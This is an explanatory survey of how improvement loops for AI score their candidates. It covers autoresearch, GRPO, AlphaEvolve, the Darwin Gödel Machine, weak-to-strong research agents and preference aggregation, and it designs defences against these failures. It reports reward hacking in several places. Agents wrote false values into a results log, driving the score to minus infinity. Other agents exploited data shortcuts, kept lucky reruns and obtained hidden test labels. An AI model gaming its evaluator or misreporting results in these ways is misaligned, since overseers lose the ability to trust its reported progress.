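# Reward structures for self-improving AI on subjective, multi-dimensional tasks

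## How an improvement loop uses a score

An improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change to a model, program or text, scores the result, and keeps or reinforces what scores better. Engineers use such loops to speed up software, find better settings for training neural networks, and train language models. The idea is decades old, but language models can now write the proposals, so a loop can run for days without a person choosing the next step.

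The score determines what the loop improves. When the task is to make a program faster, few people would dispute a score based on running time and a set of tests. Writing is harder to score. For example, a hospital might write to tell a patient that they have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. A good letter is accurate, readable, and both frank about the risk and kind, and two experienced doctors may well disagree about which of two drafts is better. Someone who wants a loop to improve these letters has to choose a substitute for the doctors' judgement, and that choice depends on how the loop uses the score.

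### The parts of a loop

Every loop has a proposer, which produces candidates. It might be a language model rewriting the letter or a coding agent editing a file. A verifier checks each candidate and returns a score or a verdict. A selection rule uses that result to decide which version to keep. The simplest rule keeps a candidate if it beats the best so far and otherwise goes back to the previous version. A memory stores the current best version and, usually, a log of what failed, so that the proposer can use them for the next candidate.

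Improvement loops differ in which part of an agent they change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model's parameters and the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them. Scaffold changes are quick to make and easy to undo. Parameter changes take longer, cost more and alter the model's behaviour across all its tasks, so a flawed score does more lasting damage when the loop uses it to change parameters.

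Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, define the problem by a starting artefact, an objective, a development evaluator and a test evaluator. The agent may check the development score any number of times. The test score comes from separate data and shows whether a gain carries over, as a held-out evaluation should, meaning a test that the loop never optimises against. Their system, Arbor, departs slightly from this because it promotes a candidate to current best only when the candidate improves the test score. Each such decision makes the test less independent, so a builder who copies the design should keep another test outside the loop.

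### Autoresearch, the plainest case

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, published *autoresearch*, a small code repository that shows all the parts of an improvement loop. It gives a coding agent a working set-up for training a small language model on one graphics processor and leaves the agent to experiment overnight. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which holds the model, the optimiser and the training procedure. It must not change `prepare.py`, which holds the data preparation and evaluation code. The human edits `program.md`, which contains the agent's instructions in plain English.

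In each turn of the loop, the agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks a single score, validation bits per byte. If the score fell, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise, it restores the earlier version. The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

Bits per byte measures how well the trained model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the validation text, the evaluation code takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adds these values up and divides by the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the score independent of vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, which would change a per-token score even if the model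 predicted the text no better. The agent cannot change the vocabulary, which `prepare.py` fixes, but Karpathy suggests that people with smaller computers shrink it. The fixed five-minute training time makes the agent's own changes comparable. A bigger model gets no extra time, so the score already accounts for its slower training. Karpathy notes that the time limit also makes results from different hardware not comparable.

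A log records each experiment's score and status. In the sample that illustrates the format, the baseline scores 0.9979. A higher learning rate lowers the score to 0.9932 and is marked "keep", while a different activation function raises it to 1.0050 and is marked "discard". The agent also has to use its own judgment to weigh complexity, which has no score. Under its instructions, a small gain is not worth much added complexity, and equal performance with less code is a win.

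In one overnight session the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a longer run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The longer run is stronger evidence, because Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model and it trained 11% faster. The overnight score was measured on the same validation text that the loop had consulted after every experiment. For this reason, *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), which used autoresearch as a baseline for a multi-agent system, treats the score as a development measure. In that paper's rerun, autoresearch needed 65 experiments to get from 0.998 to about 0.978. When it started from an already well-tuned script at 0.9777, it found nothing worth keeping in 100 attempts.

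Critics told Karpathy that the loop rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of tuning machine-learning systems by automated search. Karpathy replied that an agent writing arbitrary code and learning from past experiments was in a different class. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same task, with 24 hours of training per method and three repetitions. A code-editing agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 on average, and a classical statistical tuner restricted to 14 numerical and categorical settings reached 0.9768. The gap is far smaller than the spread between repetitions, so the result is best read as a tie. It also suggests that the fixed budget and clean metric account for much of the loop's performance, since the loop runs about as well with a proposer that knows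 nothing about language models.

Other people soon changed the metric. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents minimise the number of training steps needed to reach a target loss, and after about 10,000 runs they got it down to 2,930, against a human baseline of 2,990. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of the loop to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. Willison (2026) reported that the resulting code parsed and rendered templates 53% faster. The agent's script ran the test suite as well as the speed benchmarks. A test suite used this way can act as a gate, disqualifying any candidate that fails it, whatever its score.

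*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits autoresearch's success to a reward that is "scalar and unambiguous". This comes closer to the real requirement than Karpathy's own claim that the method should work for "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". A language model can grade a patient letter in seconds, so the letter easily meets Karpathy's condition, but the doctors still disagree.

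Even an unambiguous number can mislead if it is noisy. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) ran one unchanged system three times on 51 tasks. The totals were stable at 30, 30 and 31 passes, but 20 tasks changed outcome between runs. The paper's selection rule therefore accepts a new version only if it has at least three more passes on the validation tasks than the current version, with no increase in unsafe episodes. The paper estimates that a change with no real effect still clears this margin about 28% of the time, so it draws conclusions only from held-out tasks.

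Decisions to keep or revert a change also depend on which results the loop compares. In a loop that improved a dialogue agent, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) found that tasks selected because they had failed succeeded more often when simply rerun, 50.8% of the time against 46.4%. Comparing retests with the originally collected results would have reversed 22 of 60 keep-or-revert decisions. Gao and colleagues use a simple remedy that most loops could adopt. If a gain is no larger than the measured noise, their system repeats the run with a second random seed and keeps the change only if both runs improve.

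### Ranking candidates and changing weights

In autoresearch, the loop uses the score only to rank candidates and keep the better one. The coding agent's weights never change. This is search, and it works for any artefact that someone can save and restore, including a letter or the prompt that produces letters.

A score can also enter through training, where it changes the weights of the policy, the model being trained, seen as the thing that produces responses. A widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. The verifier gives each one a scalar reward, a single number that says how good it is. The training code then computes an advantage for each response:

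Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the policy writes four letters from the same patient's record, and a program gives 1 to each letter that states the prescribed dose correctly and 0 to the others. If two letters state it correctly, the mean is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

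| Letter | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

(Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gets advantages of about ±0.87.) The update shifts the weights so that the tokens of letters 1 and 4 become more probable and those of letters 2 and 3 less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update. In its basic form, every token in a letter gets the same advantage. If letter 2 gave the wrong dose but explained the stroke risk well, the update makes both the dose and the explanation less probable.

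With this formula, if all four letters earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If only one of the four succeeds, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success moves the weights more than a common one. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how large the differences between rewards were. If a language model grades the letters out of ten and returns 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, as if two letters had been right and two wrong. If that tenth of a point is only grading noise, it affects training as much as a real difference between right and wrong letters would.

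Both uses normally need a single number. Suppose letter A scores 9 for accuracy and 6 for kindness, and letter B scores 6 for accuracy and 9 for kindness. To rank them, someone has to decide how much accuracy a point of kindness is worth, which amounts to combining the two scores into one. A search can postpone that decision by keeping a Pareto front, which includes every candidate unless another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Someone still has to decide eventually, because the hospital can send only one letter.

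A weight update also needs a sign and a size. Rewarding accuracy alone would make letter A more probable, while rewarding kindness alone would make it less probable. The optimiser takes a single step on the weights they share, so the two rewards have to be combined into one coefficient somewhere in the calculation. Classical search methods can have a similar requirement. Ferreira and colleagues had to give their tuners a number even for runs that crashed for lack of memory, and they chose 100, whereas a valid result is close to 1.

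An improvement loop can worsen anything its score doesn't measure. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, agents improved a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, and their score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the variants. Across 217 datasets, that correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700, while the average squared error, which the agents were not optimising, worsened slightly from 0.605 to 0.611.

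Training can also run inside a search. *Athanor* (2026) describes a research agent that launches GRPO runs as its experiments. Twelve hours into one session, the agent resumed work when a validation result arrived from the first run. It checked the model's answers for repetition by compressing them, since repetitive text shrinks a great deal under compression. The model repeated itself much more when it always took its most probable next token than when it sampled. The agent rewrote the training code so that some of the practice responses were generated without sampling, and trained again. Rewards within the run changed the model's weights, while the validation result guided the agent's choice of what to run next.

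### The vocabulary of grading

A verifiable reward comes from an objective check, such as a program that compares the dose in the letter about atrial fibrillation with the dose in the prescription record. A judge is a language model used as a verifier to give an opinion on quality, such as scoring the letter 7 out of 10. A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a judge uses to mark the letter. One criterion might be that the letter names the diagnosis in plain words, and another that it explains when to call an ambulance. A pairwise preference is a verdict that one of two letters is better, with no absolute score for either. It is enough to choose between two drafts, but not to tell whether either is fit to send.

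A proxy is a measure that the loop optimises in place of the quality we want. For example, a readability formula that counts words per sentence and syllables per word is a proxy for whether the patient will understand the letter. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse. A policy trained on the readability formula might learn to raise the score by dropping the paragraph about bleeding risk, which contains long words such as "anticoagulant", even though the patient would then miss the warning.

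Agents in an autoresearch-style loop have falsified their own scores. The solo project *research loops and self-improvement* (2026) replaced the evaluation function with one that always returned the same value. Two of the three OpenAI models in the test, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.3-codex, noticed the fault, tried to repair it, and ended up writing false values into the results. The loop accepted every lower number as progress. Gpt-5.5 went straight to zero, then to negative values, and finally to minus infinity. The agents could not edit the file containing the evaluation function, but they could edit the script that recorded its output.

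When the same project substituted random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, no agent cheated or recognised that the evaluator was broken. For comparison, the entire gain in Karpathy's overnight session was 0.028.

A builder can prevent direct tampering with the score by keeping both its calculation and its recording out of the proposer's reach. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) uses an environment that fixes the metric and the editable files in advance, and in one of its tasks a protected program extracts the score from the training log. These protections don't help with the letter without its warning, because in that case the formula works as its designer intended.

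## What loops with a single verifier achieve and what they depend on

Some tasks have a score that almost nobody would dispute. Improvement loops have beaten experts on several of these tasks, in one case improving on a mathematical result that had stood for 56 years. In a well-documented recent example from AI safety research, a team of agents raised a single score far above what the researchers had achieved themselves.

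### Nine agents and one metric

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Safety researchers expect a similar problem when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, stands in for the people and labels training examples, sometimes wrongly. The agents must find a way to train a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on those labels so that it outperforms its teacher.

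The study measures success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test examples right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has closed three quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75, while a student that gets 60% right has a PGR of 0.

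In the main experiment, each example consisted of two chatbot responses, and the model had to predict which one the data set recorded as preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they were free to invent methods and worked far more hours than the 336 that two people have in a week. But the extra hours are one of the advantages of a loop, since adding agents is much easier than hiring researchers.

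Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without access to the labels. It could share findings and code with the other agents, and it could send predictions to a remote server for a PGR as often as it liked. The team also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. One successful method, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the strong model on only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the model's internal representations.

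Unlimited submissions turned the test set into a development set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so results on other data are better evidence. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that on such data the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

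The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team suspects that its way of reading the base model's preferences was too crude. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 has apparently not been tried in production. So far there is no evidence that the agents' ideas scale, though a single failed trial doesn't prove that they can't.

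The agents also hacked the reward in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some exploited shortcuts in the data that revealed the right label without the teacher's help. Others kept the results of lucky reruns, or obtained test labels that should have stayed hidden. The team detected and disqualified these entries, but each repair to the environment led to new hacks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was impractically strict. A test set of harder problems did not expose the data shortcuts, because they worked there too. The team therefore ran the loop on the chat data, which was the hardest to hack, and kept maths and code for checking the results.

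Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and notes that most alignment problems are not as neat. But the chat task is subjective, so the study could score it objectively only by treating the recorded preferences as correct. A PGR of 0.97 means the student agreed with those records almost as often as a student trained on them directly, but the loop could not test whether the preferred responses were better.

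### Evaluators in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, scores programs with a function that its user writes (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user also supplies a starting program and marks the parts that may change. The scoring function, called `evaluate`, runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. Language models propose edits, and a database stores the resulting programs with their scores. Later prompts include some of these programs as examples to build on.

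In pure mathematics the evaluator can be very short. If the goal is a large graph with a certain property, the evaluator checks that the graph has the property and returns its size. For matrix multiplication, the main score is the number of multiplications an algorithm needs, and the evaluator rounds the algorithm's coefficients so that a nearly correct method can't pass as an exact one. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, which follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needs 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

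Google also used the system on its own infrastructure. One task was to find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, and the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the loop had not used, then deployed it. The rule now recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. Another task was to speed up a piece of low-level code used to train the company's Gemini models, and the evaluator measured the code's running time on real chips. The team used half of the recorded input sizes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The code became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

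In both cases, the team restricted what a candidate could change. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that can run the job, and the other program only decides how to split a multiplication into blocks. A bad candidate could waste time or memory, but it could not send a job to an unsuitable machine or compute a wrong product. A builder who can restrict candidates this way has fewer qualities to measure.

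AlphaEvolve can optimise several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues recommend this even to users who care about only one, reporting that it "often improves results for the single target metric". They tentatively explain that programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so including them in the prompt leads the language model to more varied proposals. Their ablation study, which removes parts of the system to see what each contributes, doesn't test this claim, so it rests on the team's experience. *Scoring approaches*, part of Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve, gives the same advice. Extra measures can therefore help guide a search even if the final choice depends on a single score.

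Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* also recommends softening hard constraints during the search, because a penalty that grows with the distance from an acceptable solution gives the search more information than a plain pass or fail. The final version still has to meet the constraint, so a builder who follows this advice needs a pass-or-fail check at the end.

Even a short evaluator can take a long time to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led the system to valid solutions. Much of what they wanted became clear to them only when they saw the loop's output.

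*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own tools and workflow, while the language model inside it stays fixed. Each new version's score is the share of tasks it solves on an existing benchmark, and tests determine whether a task is solved. The two benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages. To save money on SWE-bench, each version first attempts 10 tasks, those that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and only the strongest go on to 200.

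Autoresearch discards any change that fails to lower its score, but this system keeps every version that can still edit code and favours high-scoring ones when choosing which to modify next. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks the loop used, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Since the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, the gain on unseen tasks was probably even smaller.

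Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. The agent that developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's share. The agent that developed on Polyglot made a modest gain on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues say they assume that a higher benchmark score means better coding and therefore a better ability to self-modify. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, the loop could make agents worse in that respect with each generation.

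### The conditions these loops share

All of these loops need many verdicts, so each verdict must use few resources relative to the value of an improvement, though it can be slow. Novikov and colleagues consider it practical to use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, partly because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals where its predecessor needed millions. Human verdicts are harder to scale. According to Ren and colleagues, EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. It could therefore improve only as fast as one person could review its work.

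The check also has to be repeatable. Extra tests or reruns reduce noise, but they increase the compute needed for each verdict. The Darwin Gödel Machine limits this increase by testing in stages and using the most compute on the most promising candidates.

Resistance to tampering is harder to judge in advance. The weak-to-strong team kept the labels and scoring on a separate server and removed data patterns it thought agents might exploit, but still missed several. A builder should expect a capable proposer to find weaknesses nobody listed, and have people inspect the winning methods as well as their scores.

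The last condition is that people agree a higher score is better. Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve's users that the score must consistently rise as solutions improve, which is stricter than requiring score and quality to be correlated. Among doctors' existing letters to patients, the longer ones may well explain the illness better, but a loop that rewarded length would soon produce letters too long to be useful. Counting multiplications avoids this problem, because an exact algorithm that needs fewer of them is better by that measure however far the search goes.

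Even on Google's engineering tasks, the simulator's score did not capture everything the company wanted. Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for job scheduling partly because engineers can read, debug and predict the short program it produced, and the simulator measured none of these qualities. A higher simulated score was enough to choose between readable programs, but it would not have been enough to choose between a readable program and an opaque neural network.

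### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Software project maintainers want more from a change than passing tests, even though software seems to meet all four conditions. Automated tests take few resources to run, are repeatable, and give results that are hard to dispute. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares test results with maintainers' standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests about 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

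METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, and none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't implement the core functionality correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a task from scratch. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

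METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addresses both weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

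Maintainers rejected some changes for their style, but others because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and the agents had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. But the Darwin Gödel Machine optimised for this benchmark using the same kind of test, so its rise from 20% to 50% probably includes changes that a maintainer would reject.

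A maintainer's verdict is closer to what the project needs than a test result, but the 68% figure also shows that it is less repeatable. The maintainers rated the human-written changes as about 90% ready on average, so much of the disagreement was about minor remaining work.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into an automatic score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark. Maintainers of the projects involved supplied the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover whether the change works and breaks nothing else, whether its tests are meaningful, and whether the code is readable and confined to what the task requires. Programs check some criteria and a language model judges others. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and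 other changes get a weighted total.

One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, so testing the output doesn't reveal the difference. This solution fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changes where the function prints, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the new place.

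Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both without being told. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. The new tasks are also larger, so stricter criteria may not explain the whole drop.

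Merged code is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the merged version, and its audits often found subtle flaws in the merged code, including one security vulnerability. FrontierCode's single score is meaningful only because maintainers first decided which faults should block a change and how much the others should count.

### A checklist for a single verifier

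The patient letter contains parts that suit a single verifier, such as the prescribed dose, and parts that don't. These questions help to tell them apart:

1. **Can a program measure the result?** Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* lists direct measurement, reliable simulation, and a predictive model checked against fresh data. A program can check the dose, but it can't directly measure kindness.
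2. **Is the check affordable at the scale of the loop?** The budget has to cover every rejected candidate as well as the few that the loop keeps.
3. **Does the same output get nearly the same score each time?** The variation should be clearly smaller than the gains that the builder hopes to detect.
4. **Can a bad output earn a high score?** Before a task goes into FrontierCode, its author has to try to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as Lu and colleagues describe. The author also writes an unusual but valid solution to make sure that it passes.
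5. **Do competent people agree that the higher-scoring output is better?** They should compare outputs without seeing the scores, including some from late in a trial run, when the loop has had time to push the score to an extreme.
6. **What could get worse without lowering the score?** The builder can stop the loop from changing it, as Google did with job scheduling, or add a gate.
7. **Is there a test from a different source that the loop never uses?** New examples from the same data set may contain the same shortcuts.

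## Deciding whether one score can represent the quality you want

The parts of the patient letter that a program can't check are hard to score for several reasons. Some qualities conflict, as when a franker account of the stroke risk makes the letter less kind. Doctors may also disagree because they care about different things, even when nobody has made a mistake. And two very different letters may both be good, so a score that always favours one style causes the loop to stop producing the other.

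These problems need different remedies. Someone has to set priorities when qualities conflict, and decide whose priorities count when doctors disagree. If many letters are good, the score should rate them about equally. A builder can test for all three problems with a few dozen letters and a handful of doctors before writing any code.

### Qualities that conflict

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) went further and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. It argued that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and treated methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special cases.

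*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2021) argues that some kinds of intelligent behaviour need several rewards, and that relying on a single reward would make a very capable system too likely to act unsafely.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that one number can represent a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal meet five conditions. The preferences have to cover gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes, because a model produces different letters with different probabilities.

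| Condition | What it requires | How a hospital could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | It refuses to compare a frank letter with a kind one |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | It prefers whichever letter wins on more qualities |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them | It caps the share of letters that may omit a warning |
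| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | It accepts no added chance of a wrong dose, however small, for any gain in readability |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two options multiplies the strength of the preference by a factor between 0 and 1 | It wants the letter to explain the stroke risk exactly once, in any paragraph |

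The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Together they guarantee a utility function u that ranks all the options and gives every gamble the average utility of its outcomes:

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

Here the gamble yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues added, lets us split the utility u into a reward for each step. If t is a step and h is everything that follows it, then u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where r(t) is the step's reward and γ(t) is the factor in the table.

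Not every loop needs all five axioms. A search that only ranks finished letters needs completeness and transitivity. Training also needs independence and continuity, because it maximises the average score of a model's letters. Temporal γ-indifference matters only if the verifier rewards each paragraph without seeing the others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that step-by-step rewards like these cannot express some tasks. A verifier that reads the whole letter, by contrast, can easily check that the letter explains the risk exactly once.

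Independence is the condition a sensible organisation is most likely to break without noticing. Suppose the hospital wants its letters to be as readable as possible, provided that no more than 5% omit the warning about bleeding. It compares three models and then considers splitting its letters between two of them.

| Option | Average readability | Letters without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 6 | 2% |
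| Model Q | 9 | 8% |
| Model R | 5 | 0% |
| Half P, half R | 5.5 | 1% |
| Half Q, half R | 7 | 4% |

The hospital prefers P to Q because Q breaks the limit. But when it mixes each with R, both mixtures are within the limit, so it prefers the one with Q, which is more readable. No fixed penalty reproduces both choices. If the hospital deducts λ points of readability for each percentage point of missing warnings, it needs λ above 0.5 to prefer P to Q, and below 0.5 to prefer the mixture with Q. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal to show why limits on averages can't always be turned into a single reward.

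Completeness is harder to check, because a doctor who can't choose between two letters may think them equally good or may have no way to compare them. Philosophers distinguish the two cases by slightly improving one option. If the doctor thinks the letters are equally good, correcting a clumsy sentence in one should make it better than the other. If the doctor still can't choose, the letters may be incomparable, though the correction may also have been too small to notice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can't encode goals that allow such incomparability or values with no common measure.

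So Silver and colleagues are right about goals whose trade-offs people have settled, but as Vamplew and colleagues argue, many goals have trade-offs that people haven't settled. Even when all five conditions hold, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable scalar reward exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing that reward, but it needs access to the full set of preferences, and a hospital has at most a few hundred verdicts from busy doctors.

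### A cycle of better drafts

A reasonable rule for choosing between drafts can break transitivity. If a doctor marks three drafts on three qualities and, when comparing two drafts, prefers the one that wins on at least two qualities, the doctor can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Draft | Accuracy | Readability | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

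Draft A beats draft B on accuracy and readability, B beats draft C on accuracy and kindness, and C beats A on readability and kindness. If the draft that wins on more qualities is judged better, a score s that matched these judgments would need s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which is impossible. Each draft's marks add up to 6, and any weighted total must contradict at least one of the three judgments.

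A loop that uses this rule can get worse while its log shows nothing but improvements. Suppose the current best draft has marks of (4, 3, 2), and each new candidate competes only with the current best:

1. (1, 4, 3) beats (4, 3, 2) on readability and kindness.
2. (2, 1, 4) beats (1, 4, 3) on accuracy and kindness.
3. (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 4) on accuracy and readability.

After three accepted changes, the draft is worse than the original on every quality. Comparing each candidate with several earlier versions, not only the latest, would reveal the decline.

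To find out whether qualities conflict, the builder can ask doctors to mark the same 20 or 30 letters on each quality separately, then choose the better letter overall from pairs of them. If letters that do well on one quality nearly always do well on the others, a single score loses little. If they don't, the builder can check whether one set of weights reproduces most of a doctor's choices. The builder can also have each doctor compare every pair in a small set. Five letters make ten pairs and ten groups of three. A doctor who flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the groups on average, so a rate near that suggests that the verdicts are mostly noise. If a doctor produces the same cycle on a second attempt, that suggests a rule like the one above.

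### What happens when a loop pools its raters

The same cycle can arise between people. If each column in the table of drafts held one doctor's overall marks, every doctor would have a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences would still form a cycle. Someone who builds a loop that trains a reward model on pooled verdicts never sees this cycle, because the model has to give every letter a single score.

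*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) examines what a single score learned from preferences means. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater followed. It proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its total wins against all the others.

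The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, predicts the chance that one letter beats another from the difference between their scores. The best-fitting scores make each letter's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. So if raters compare all pairs equally often, a letter with more wins gets a higher score, whichever letters it beat.

Suppose five doctors compare a frank letter, a gentle letter and a vague one. Three rank the letters frank, gentle, vague, and the other two rank them gentle, vague, frank.

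| Letter | Wins against frank | Wins against gentle | Wins against vague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gentle | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Vague | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The frank letter beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the gentle letter gets the highest score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these verdicts predicts that the gentle letter beats the frank one about 58% of the time, but it actually wins 40% of the time. If the builder had left out the vague letter, which no doctor ranks first, the frank letter would have scored highest. In a loop, the weak candidates in the comparison data can therefore affect which strong candidate wins.

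Raters can also exploit this. If the three doctors who prefer the frank letter falsely ranked the vague letter above the gentle one, the gentle letter would drop to four wins and the frank letter would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever they want to influence the trained model.

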